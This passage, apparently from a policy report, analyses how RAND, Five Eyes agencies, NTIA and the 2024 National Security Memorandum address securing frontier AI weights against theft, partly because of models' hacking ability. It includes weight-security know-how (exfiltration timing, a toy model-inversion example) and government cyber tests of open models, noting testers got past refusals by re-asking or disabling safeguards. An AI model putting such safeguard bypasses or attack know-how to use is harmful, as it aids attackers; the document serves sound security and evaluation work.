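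The 2026 standard largely avoids the problem. It covers training, research and internal use on a network with no outside connections, so a model on that network could not serve customers over the internet. This suits a company that keeps its best model for its own research, but is much less useful to one whose most capable hacking model is also a public product, because copies of the weights would have to run outside the protected network.

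The lower levels are easier to reach. RAND thought developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and running a programme against insider threats. The impossibility of SL5 therefore does not excuse a developer that fails to keep out criminals.

### Would it slow research too much?

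RAND accepts that strong security hinders work. Popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives researchers full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids on ordinary systems. A company would have to adapt those tools or move the work to an isolated room. SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of speed and convenience, and gives the security team a veto over product decisions.

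Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through interfaces that make copying difficult. In its 2026 report, RAND expects protecting algorithmic insights to conflict more sharply with productivity, because at the top security levels a company might have to restrict researchers' travel and conversations.

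Nevo answers that the country should prepare for SL5 without necessarily adopting it. Developing secure chips and buildings does not in itself slow research, and companies or the government could decide later whether to use them. This is a good answer to the objection that preparing would slow research, but working under SL5 would still slow it.

Waiting is also risky if the concern is hacking. The task force aims to switch on SL5 within three to six months of a decision, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. If a company waited until tests revealed a dangerous hacking skill, an open-weight model might have much of that skill by the time the defences were ready. The company would have to decide before the model was finished to avoid this. Nevo's pilot sites could help, since they are partly meant for emergency use with models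 that turn out to need protection after training.

### Official documents and the levels

The 2023 White House pledge and Biden's executive order could not have cited RAND's finished scale because they came before it. The Seoul commitments, from the same month as RAND's report, do not specify a level. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 came after the report but set no security level for companies to reach.

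RAND did not design the levels for direct use as law, and describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It provides for no body to certify that a company has reached a level. The scale does well on three of the five tests for a concrete demand: the asset, the attacker and the measure. It includes outside testing from SL2 upwards but attaches no consequence to failure.

The scale clearly draws on official standards, however. SL3 includes NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 calls for the strictest set of security controls the US government applies to commercial cloud services, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, starts from earlier government work on the security of supercomputers.

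An official text can therefore call for part of what RAND recommends without mentioning RAND. For example, a rule that held AI developers to the contractor standard would cover one part of SL3. RAND separately lists limits on reading and copying weights, so the rule would have to state those too.

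## 2023–2026: joint guidance from the Five Eyes agencies

Six weeks before RAND published its security levels, the National Security Agency and its closest foreign partners issued advice on protecting weights. The advice is part of a series of joint documents from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. None of these documents creates a legal duty or sets a penalty for ignoring its advice.

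### The November 2023 guidelines

The earliest of these documents, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, came out a few weeks after the Bletchley summit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote it with CISA, its American counterpart. Its signatories were 23 agencies from 18 countries, including Japan, Germany, Israel and Nigeria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and RAND contributed to the text.

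The guidelines are for "providers" of AI systems, meaning anyone who develops one, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. They cover every kind of machine learning, so providers include both frontier developers and small firms selling software that sorts X-rays. CISA (2023) described the guidelines as "essential recommendations" that complement the voluntary commitments companies had made at the White House.

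The advice on weights is brief. Attackers may be able to reproduce what a model does by acquiring its weights or by sending it many queries, so providers should follow standard security practice and put controls on the query interface. Providers should also compute a cryptographic hash of the model file as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one weight changes, so anyone who receives the file can check it for tampering. A hash does not protect against theft, because a stolen copy has the same hash as the original.

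The guidelines also treat weights as a danger to whoever downloads them, because a model file from an outside source can contain hidden code that runs when the file is opened. They advise providers to scan such files and open them in isolation.

### Who the April 2024 guidance is for

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), an 11-page information sheet, gives the most specific advice on weights in the series. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, set up in September 2023, led the work. CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of the other four Five Eyes countries were co-authors.

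The sheet is for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, on their own premises or in a private cloud. NSA (2024) wrote it for defence contractors and the owners of National Security Systems, the government networks that handle classified or military information, but thought others could use the advice too. It does not apply to organisations that only use a model running on another company's servers. The sheet refers readers to the 2023 guidelines for advice on designing and developing AI systems, so the document that covers laboratories training frontier models is the less specific of the two.

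This choice of readers limits how much the advice can do to prevent the theft of frontier models. An organisation needs a model's weights to run it on its own machines, so it often uses an open-weight model, whose weights don't need to be kept secret unless the organisation has trained the model further on private data. The advice matters much more for a cloud company that hosts another firm's closed model, because its servers hold a copy worth stealing.

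The sheet could influence developers indirectly. It tells deployers to require the system's main developer to provide a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. It also suggests writing security requirements into contracts. A large customer could use both to press a developer for better protection.

### What the measures prevent

The sheet has a short section on protecting weights, with three measures, and includes others under more general headings.

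One measure is to harden the interfaces that give access to the weights. The NSA gives the example of a programming interface that returns only the data a task requires, to hinder model inversion, which means working backwards from a model's outputs to what is inside it. A toy spam filter shows why extra output is risky. Suppose the filter checks an email for two features, x₁ and x₂, and reports the probability p that the email is spam. It has two weights and a constant:

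ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

An attacker who knows this formula needs only three queries to recover the whole model. If an email with neither feature gets a probability of 0.5, b is 0. If one with only the first feature gets 0.88, w₁ is about 2, and if one with only the second gets 0.27, w₂ is about −1. Three queries would not have been enough if the filter had returned only "spam" or "not spam".

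A frontier model has far too many weights and too complex a formula for an attacker to recover the whole file this way. Limiting the output mainly makes it harder to copy a model's abilities through queries. State hackers who have broken into the server can copy the file directly, without using the interface.

The sheet also recommends hardware protection for stored weights "as feasible". Computers leak information through their power use, timing and electromagnetic signals, and a nearby attacker can sometimes reconstruct secrets from these. Shielding reduces the leaks, and switching off communication features that the hardware doesn't need leaves a thief fewer ways to get data out. A state could also tamper with equipment before delivery or exploit a zero-day in a chip's built-in software. The sheet advises installing manufacturers' security updates, but no update exists yet for a zero-day.

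The strongest wording in the section is about weight storage, which deployers should "aggressively isolate". They could keep the weights in a protected vault, in a separate, highly restricted part of the network, or in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device normally used for encryption keys. The sheet separately advises encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in such a module. These steps protect against someone who steals a disk, or who breaks into the office network and searches for valuable files.

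Isolated storage protects the weights less while a model is in use, because a copy must be in working memory, outside that storage, in a form the chips can compute with. The sheet recommends running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, which are software barriers between a program and the rest of the computer. A state that knows of an unpatched flaw in that software may be able to get past the barrier.

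The sheet recommends limiting access to the weights to privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can reach them alone. It also recommends that administrators log in from dedicated, locked-down computers and use a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture. These measures would stop a single bribed employee and most thieves who rely on stolen passwords. A state could still recruit two people, take over both of their computers, or attack the access software. The sheet also sets no limit on the number of privileged users, whereas RAND's SL3 allows no more than 20 people to make full copies.

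Logging is meant to catch attacks that get past the other defences. The sheet advises deployers to record the model's inputs, outputs and errors, and to set up automatic alerts. It also advises them to watch for frequent or repetitive queries, which can be a sign of automated attack, and to use software that learns each employee's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Skilled intruders can imitate normal behaviour or delete records, although the unchangeable log backups that the sheet recommends make deletion harder.

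An alert is useful only if someone responds in time. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, copying a one-terabyte model would take:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

A thief who started at midnight could finish before the day shift arrived. The sheet calls for a way to cut all inbound connections in a major incident, but that alone would not stop a program already sending data out. Firewalls that permit only approved connections can restrict where data goes, but the sheet does not call for a limit on how much leaves. RAND relies on such a limit more heavily than on any other defence for large weight files.

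### Protection against states

The sheet does not specify how strong an attacker the measures should withstand. It refers to "malicious cyber actors" and leaves each organisation to consider its own threats. It therefore fails the attacker test, one of the five tests for a concrete demand, though it passes the tests for the asset and the measure. It partly passes the test for a check, because it recommends audits and break-in tests by outside experts, but the agencies would not see the results. It fails the test for a consequence because it sets none for falling short.

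The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2025, requires the NSA to develop guidance specifically on defending AI technology from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The NSA must also identify which parts of the supply chain would help those adversaries make progress if they gained access. It may publish the guidance in classified form, and the section sets no deadline. The section's stated concerns are rivals' progress in AI and attacks on AI systems, and it doesn't give a model's hacking ability as a reason to protect the model. A separate bill, the US Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, would require an official playbook to consider secure government sites with protection for weights.

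### Why the agencies call weights valuable

In the conclusion of the April 2024 sheet, the NSA and its partners call weights "a particularly critical component to protect" because they embody costly computing power, training data that may be sensitive, and improvements to algorithms. This repeats the commercial argument from the 2023 White House pledge and adds some concern for private data.

Two passages come closer to addressing the misuse of a stolen model. In the introduction, the agencies warn that attackers may "co-opt deployed AI systems and apply them to malicious ends". Just before the passage on weights, they advise organisations to prevent theft of sensitive data and limit misuse of AI systems, then give weights as an example. They don't specify the misuse or link it to hacking ability. A reader could infer that stolen weights are dangerous because of what the model can do, but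 the misuse could just as well be fraud or propaganda.

The 2023 guidelines are more ambiguous. They tell providers to understand the value of their models and other assets, including where these represent significant investment and "where access to them enables an attacker", but do not explain what the access enables an attacker to do. One possibility is an attack on the system that uses the model. For example, a criminal who has the weights of a fraud detector can calculate how each change to a transaction would alter the model's output, and adjust the transaction until it passes, instead of guessing and risking detection. This reading suits a document that covers all machine learning systems, most of which have no hacking ability.

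In their advice on assessing threats, the guidelines tell providers to expect some threats to grow as AI makes new automated attacks possible. Nevo later made a similar argument for SL5, and this reasoning applies even to systems that cannot hack.

The agencies knew about the other argument when they published the guidelines. Four weeks earlier, Biden had signed an executive order that defined dangerous models partly by their ability to find and exploit software flaws. In the NCSC's announcement, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W described the guidelines as complementing that order. The agencies still wrote about AI as something to defend from hackers, which is their usual work, and left the dangers of the models themselves to others.

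### Data, supply chains and agents

When the NSA released the April 2024 sheet, it listed "model security" among the subjects it planned to cover with its partners. The later joint documents dealt mainly with other parts of AI systems.

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) came out in May from the same agencies, except Canada's. It is meant for organisations that use AI daily, particularly defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" them to review it. It mainly addresses poisoning, in which an attacker inserts false or malicious examples into the training data. Poisoned data changes a model's behaviour because training turns the data into weights. The agencies recommend digital signatures on the datasets used at every stage that affects the weights, so that nobody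 can alter the data unnoticed. The signatures protect the weights against sabotage during training, but they don't stop a thief from copying the finished file.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published joint advice on AI supply chains in October 2025. Agencies from Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined those of the Five Eyes in producing it, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reported that the advice was for organisations that deploy, develop or buy AI. It was meant to help them decide what to ask of their suppliers.

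The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) followed in May 2026. Agencies from all five countries co-wrote it, and it covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) notes that the guidance is for organisations that design and develop agents as well as those that operate them. Among other things, the agencies suggest considering whether to use a lower-risk method instead of an agent, or to drop a low-value task altogether.

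### The June 2026 warning

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies turned to the hacking ability of frontier models on 22 June 2026 in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), signed by six agency heads, two from the United States and one from each of the other countries. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months, not years. New Zealand's announcement of the statement, the NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), attributed the change to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale".

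The statement makes a strong case that AI can hack, but it does not mention weights or model theft. The agency heads advised company boards and executives to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent".

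The intended readers explain much of the omission, since banks and water companies have no frontier weights to guard. The advice is also useful whether attackers steal a capable model, subscribe to one or download an open one. But the statement ends with an appeal to leaders across industry "including vendors", and AI developers are vendors, so it could have asked them there to protect the models that worried the agencies.

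Press coverage came closer than the Five Eyes statement to the subject of protecting model weights. The statement names no hostile state, but Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connected the warning to fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could quickly catch up with American AI. Stealing weights would be one way to catch up.

Ministers from the same five countries met in Sydney in August. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), commits them to seeking timely access to frontier models for cyber security. They also discussed which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny". The communiqué does not list any of these characteristics, though hacking ability would be an obvious candidate. It also does not mention protecting weights.

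### Is this just ordinary security advice?

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the 2023 guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security principles. The agencies would probably agree that the principles were not new, since they wrote in the 2024 sheet that models "are software" and that normal security requirements apply to them too.

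The agencies repeat the basics because AI developers may neglect them. The UK NCSC guidelines warn that security often becomes secondary when development is fast. According to the UK NCSC announcement of the guidelines, Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, had argued in June 2023 that developers needed to build security in from the start because adding it to finished systems would be dangerous. Ordinary defences also stop many real thieves, since stealing a password and copying an unencrypted file takes no special knowledge of AI, even if the file contains model weights.

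The criticism applies more strongly to frontier developers. RAND's 2026 report on protecting algorithmic insights judged that most of them might already be carrying out the measures at its lower levels, which are close to industry best practice. They need government advice on the harder steps. The 2024 sheet offers some, such as shielding computers against electromagnetic leaks and requiring two people to open a file, which few ordinary businesses do. But it mostly treats weights as one more kind of sensitive data, alongside outputs and logs, and so makes little use of the file's enormous size, which makes weights easier to guard than most secrets.

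The evidence of uptake is mainly that other organisations have passed the advice on. The American Hospital Association shared the UK NCSC's guidelines with its members, and the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists both the guidelines and the 2024 sheet as references. An AI adoption guide from the Illinois regulator of lawyers reproduces the NSA's advice on isolating weights, though law offices that use a chatbot over the internet hold no weights themselves. In 2023 the NCSC invited feedback on how organisations had put the guidelines into practice. None of these examples shows a frontier developer changing how it stores its weights, and helping to write the 2023 guidelines did not commit the laboratories involved to following them.

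## July 2024: the NTIA report on openly released weights

The Five Eyes agencies advised organisations on how to keep weights secret. In his 2023 executive order, President Biden had asked for advice on openly releasing the weights of dual-use foundation models. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications and internet policy.

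NTIA invited public comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its conclusions on 30 July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). They were advice to the president and did not bind any company.

The report's analysis of hacking is also relevant to theft, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can use them as a thief could, but none of the report's recommendations concerns theft.

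### The marginal-risk test

NTIA looked at how much danger or benefit open release adds to what already exists, which it called marginal risk or benefit. An effect counts only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
2. It is greater than the effect of older technology, such as search engines, and of smaller AI models.
3. Future open models would add it, over and above the open models already published.

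The last condition matters only when the proposed policy is to restrict release, because nobody can take back files that people have already downloaded.

For example, a new open model that writes scam emails tailored to each victim would meet the first two conditions, because closed chatbots refuse many such requests and older mass-mailing software cannot do the tailoring. But if last year's open model writes the emails equally well, the new model fails the third condition, and blocking it would protect nobody. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another one.

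The agency acknowledged a weakness in the test. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model may arrive only after its release, when a restriction can no longer work.

The agency also limited its study to models with at least 10 billion parameters, to fit the definition in Biden's order. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion, fell below that limit but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

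### Attack and defence in 2024

NTIA examined two of the dangers named in Biden's order: automated hacking and weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts. In the report, hacking ability is thus an explicit reason to consider keeping weights closed.

Attackers need far fewer resources to adapt an open model than to train a new one, and may find it easier than getting round a closed model's safeguards. Groups that hack regularly could gain the most, because they have data from past operations to train the model on and systems to practise against. They might use it to write malware, find security flaws, clone voices for scams or attack other AI models. Automation could also produce more attacks than the police can handle. NTIA cited a case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain employees' login credentials.

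Open weights also help defenders. A company can run an open model on its own machines to analyse sensitive data without sending it to an outside firm. Programmers can find and fix flaws using the same model abilities that help attackers, and security testers who imitate foreign hackers need the kinds of model those hackers use. NTIA cautioned that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, which makes openness less important to defence.

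NTIA could not tell how much open models added to the danger. Weaker attackers had been getting better tools for years, such as Metasploit, a free collection of attack programs. Many hackers also might not bother to rebuild their methods around AI. The agency thought help with phishing and other deception might be the most significant near-term risk.

OpenAI had told NTIA about state-linked hackers who used ChatGPT, a closed model. The agency took this as a sign that adversaries may choose closed models even when open ones are available. But OpenAI could disrupt those hackers partly because they were using its service.

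### The recommendation

NTIA compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, finding the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out in the future.

The first step was to collect evidence. The government would standardise tests and audits and, where it had the authority, require them for certain closed models, because closed models show what open models may soon be able to do. It would also define which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, and pay for research on risks and safeguards.

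The second step was to evaluate the evidence. Officials would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. They would also develop better measures of danger than parameter counts, and hire technical, legal and social experts.

The third step was to act if the marginal risks began to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The strongest option was to ban all public access to a class of models. Milder options were to require a licence before release, or to let the public use a model only on the developer's servers. Officials could also leave the model unrestricted and better protect the possible targets of its misuse, for example with improved phishing filters. NTIA mentioned export law and new legislation as possible legal bases but did not examine them in detail. It also noted that some commenters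 thought the First Amendment protected the publication of weights.

Meanwhile, the government would keep supporting open models, perhaps with subsidies. The accompanying fact sheet from NTIA (2024) presented the whole package as support for making weights widely available.

The weakest part of the plan was the government's readiness to act. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

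Supporters of open models welcomed the report. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) praised the agency for recognising that open models benefit public safety, competition and research. The campaign group Public Knowledge summarised the report as finding too little evidence to justify restrictions, but the report also found too little evidence to rule them out in future.

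### What would have triggered action

Officials were to choose indicators for each risk and set a threshold for each indicator, but NTIA did not set any thresholds for hacking. If the thresholds were crossed, officials would have to consider a response, though no particular response was required.

The report's one worked example concerns a person who uses a model to build a weapon. The two indicators are how much education the person still needs and how hard the materials are to buy. If the person needs a doctorate and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, the government does nothing. If an average adult could build the weapon with the same regulated materials, the only listed response is to restrict the models. If the person needs a master's degree and specialist suppliers sell the materials without legal restrictions, officials could restrict either the models or the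 materials.

The example does not carry over easily to hacking, because a hacker needs no regulated materials. A cyber version might instead consider how well defended the target is. A model that lets a novice break into a neglected office network would then be less alarming than one that lets a novice break into a well-defended bank. Officials could require the targets to improve their defences instead of restricting materials.

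### What freedom to publish means for closed models

The report complicates the argument that weights should be guarded because models can help with hacking. If the government thinks this danger is too small to justify stopping a company from publishing a model, it can hardly cite the same danger to demand that the company spend heavily on preventing the model's theft. Once an equally capable model is free to download, stealing the closed one also gives a hacker no new abilities.

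That November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that the developer of an open model cannot monitor its use for harm, and that closed companies invest "vast resources" in preventing theft for this reason. This reasoning holds only for a model that can do something open models cannot.

The objection therefore defeats the argument that hacking ability is a reason to guard every closed model, but not the argument for guarding the most capable ones. It also wrongly treats theft and publication as equally harmful. When a developer publishes a model, defenders get it at the same time as attackers, and the developer can first test it, warn software makers or remove some of its abilities. If someone steals the model, defenders get neither a copy nor a warning.

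It can therefore be worth preventing the theft of a model that is not capable enough to justify banning its publication. A government could, without contradicting itself, let a company publish such a model's weights and still require it to guard them until it does. The level of ability at which theft becomes worth preventing depends on what the best open models can do, and rises as they improve.

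### How far behind open models were in 2026

In an April 2024 submission from CNAS, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might increase the lag between closed models and comparable open ones. In hacking, the lag has since shrunk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

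AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026.

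Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. An attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

The two governments then tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws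 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports no verified solutions on the harder of its test sets.

Kimi K3 seems to meet all three conditions of the marginal-risk test for attacks on weakly defended networks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas testers had to switch off the safeguards in the public versions of the American models. Metasploit needs a person to choose and combine its programs, but K3 once carried out the whole attack by itself. K3 also outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model for hacking a month earlier. The evidence is weaker for well-defended targets, since the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route in. The evidence also does not cover the benefits of openness, which NTIA would have weighed against the risk.

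The lag sets a rough limit on what guarding weights can achieve. If a thief steals a model on the day of its release, hackers gain a lead of about four to seven months over what they could download. If the theft comes three months later, the lead is about one to four months. AISI counts the lag from release dates, so a model that a company has not yet released is worth guarding for longer. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

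Such a short lead time is a problem for the plan to monitor first and act later. NTIA's report came out nine months after Biden commissioned it, and at the 2026 pace an open model could have caught up before officials finished a study that took as long.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to limit the danger while still releasing its weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the new model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. That aim closely matches NTIA's third condition.

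Moonshot compared two versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The one trained with the attack material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the one it released solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3 per cent. The share of the improvement that the cuts removed was:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 0.17

About five-sixths of the gain in hacking ability remained, probably because much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

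The cuts look more effective when K3.1 Pro is compared with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that without the cuts, but the released version scored lower. By this one measure, Moonshot did not give hackers a more capable model than they could already download.

The effect may not last, because anyone can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, and a group with its own attack data could train some of the missing skill back in. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer to run, so it is more useful to an organised group than to an amateur at home.

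Once anyone could download K3.1 Pro, hacking ability at its level was no longer a good reason to protect a closed model's weights. That argument can now be made only for more capable models, and Moonshot itself ranks K3.1 Pro behind the best closed ones.

### The debate in 2026

Supporters of open weights no longer argue mainly that the risk is unproven. R Street's *Model Panic* accepts that open models carry risks and asks whether controlling access to one provider controls the capability or only determines who can get it easily. The lag between closed and open models partly answers this question, because a capability that only a few closed models have can still be controlled for some months.

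Other supporters cite competition with China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure and that American rules penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. In Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), industry supporters point to open-source software, which underlies most of the internet and systems used by the American military. The comparison is weaker for hacking, because users of open-source software want the flaws that volunteers find to be fixed, whereas someone who downloads a model in order to hack does not want it made safer.

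Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, replied that its main worry was authoritarian states using powerful models for military superiority or repression, and that it was "irrelevant" whether such models had open weights. It suggested that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese military. Anthropic based this argument on national power and did not single out hacking.

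Critics of the current policy want more done before models are released. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that governments are promoting open models while doing little about the risks. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, in which developers could release a model more widely once they had assessed its risks and shown it to be safe. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, since most of the capable ones are now Chinese.

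That change has weakened the case for an American ban. In 2024, many American open models were ahead of most closed models from other countries, so an American restriction would have covered many of the most capable open models. Even then, NTIA warned that the risks would persist unless other capable countries also restricted release.

Much now depends on the Chinese government. President Xi Jinping called for openness in a July 2026 speech, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that he also called for security and control. Nine days before the speech, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with a ban on public release among the options, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). In October, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the most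 powerful Chinese models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Later that month, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* said China's draft export controls could mark a shift away from the country's long-standing support for open models.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the lag would probably grow, and stolen American weights would stay useful to hackers for longer. That would strengthen the case for guarding those weights even if the American models did not change.

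## October 2024: the National Security Memorandum

NTIA's July 2024 report concerned weights that developers choose to publish. On 24 October, President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, which covers protecting American AI from foreign spies. His 2023 executive order had called for such a memorandum, and NSM-25 uses that order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

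NSM-25 gives instructions to government agencies, many of them about the agencies' own use of AI. Section 3.2 deals with foreign spying on American AI, and section 3.3 with the dangers of AI models, including their use for hacking. The definitions in section 7 mention weights. The memorandum also has a classified annex.

### Protection from foreign intelligence

According to section 3.2, foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own national security goals. They have used research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage to collect American scientific knowledge. The section makes it government policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence threats "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities".

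This reason would apply just as well to a model that could not hack. Section 3.2's choice of attacker also fits this reason. The section does not mention criminal gangs, which could do great damage with a stolen hacking model without threatening the American lead in AI. If hacking had been the main concern, the section would probably have included them.

The White House fact sheet published with the memorandum gives the same reason, that competitors "want to upend U.S. AI leadership". It also says that spying on rivals' operations against the AI sector is now a "top-tier intelligence priority", and that agencies must give developers the security information they need to protect their inventions. Both points go further than the memorandum's public text, which orders a review of intelligence priorities and promises companies "appropriate" help.

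### Tests of hacking ability

Section 3.3 made the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover how well a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities.

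The NSA had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. These would measure how far a misused model "could accelerate offensive cyber operations". Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days of finishing a test.

If a model turned out to be dangerous, the institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Those recommendations could include better protection for the weights, but the section does not require stronger security for a model that does well on the hacking tests.

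### Weights as critical technical artifacts

The memorandum introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make a model's capabilities much cheaper to recreate, attain or use if someone other than the developer had it. Under the AI methods of the time, weights always count, and training data and code count "in some cases". The difference makes sense because a thief with only the training data would still have to pay for the training.

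The term "critical technical artifacts" appears in only two places outside the definitions. In section 3.2, the memorandum warns that foreign actors may obtain such artifacts by "gray-zone methods", such as making a company transfer technology or store data locally as a condition of doing business, and says the government "must guard against these risks". It also instructs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, to consider whether a deal would give a foreign investor access to these artifacts.

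If a foreign fund offered to buy a fifth of an American AI company and wanted its own engineers to work there, the committee would have to consider whether those engineers could access the weights. The instruction would do nothing to stop the fund's government from hacking into the company's servers.

### Joining the sections together

The public text of NSM-25 never gives hacking ability as a reason to protect weights. A reader can get close to that conclusion by combining three sections:

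1. Government tests may show that a model is very good at hacking (section 3.3).
2. Anyone who has the model's weights can use its capabilities much more cheaply (section 7).
3. Those capabilities include hacking.
4. The government must guard against foreign actors obtaining weights (section 3.2).

The reader has to supply the third step, which is obvious. It is harder to conclude that the government must guard the weights because of the models' hacking ability, since Section 3.2 gives a different reason, the American lead, and doesn't refer to the tests.

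The definition's phrase "using the model's capabilities" gives the inference some support. If the drafters had cared only about rivals learning to build similar models, "recreating" would have been enough. By adding "using", they recognised that a thief can benefit just by running the stolen model, which is one premise of the hacking argument.

But "capabilities" covers everything a model can do, from translation to chip design, and a rival could use any of these to catch up with the United States. The definition would also cover the weights of a model with no hacking ability. The memorandum therefore at most implies that hacking ability is a reason to protect weights, and does so more weakly than the 2023 order. In that order, the definition that mentioned hacking also determined which companies had to report on their weights.

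Section 3.3 comes closer to linking hacking ability with protection from theft. It told the institute to advise developers on managing risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness" from dual-use foundation models. Section 7 defines AI security to include protection from theft, and the 2023 definition of dual-use foundation models includes hacking ability. Guidance based on these definitions could cover both hacking and theft, and the institute's later draft did.

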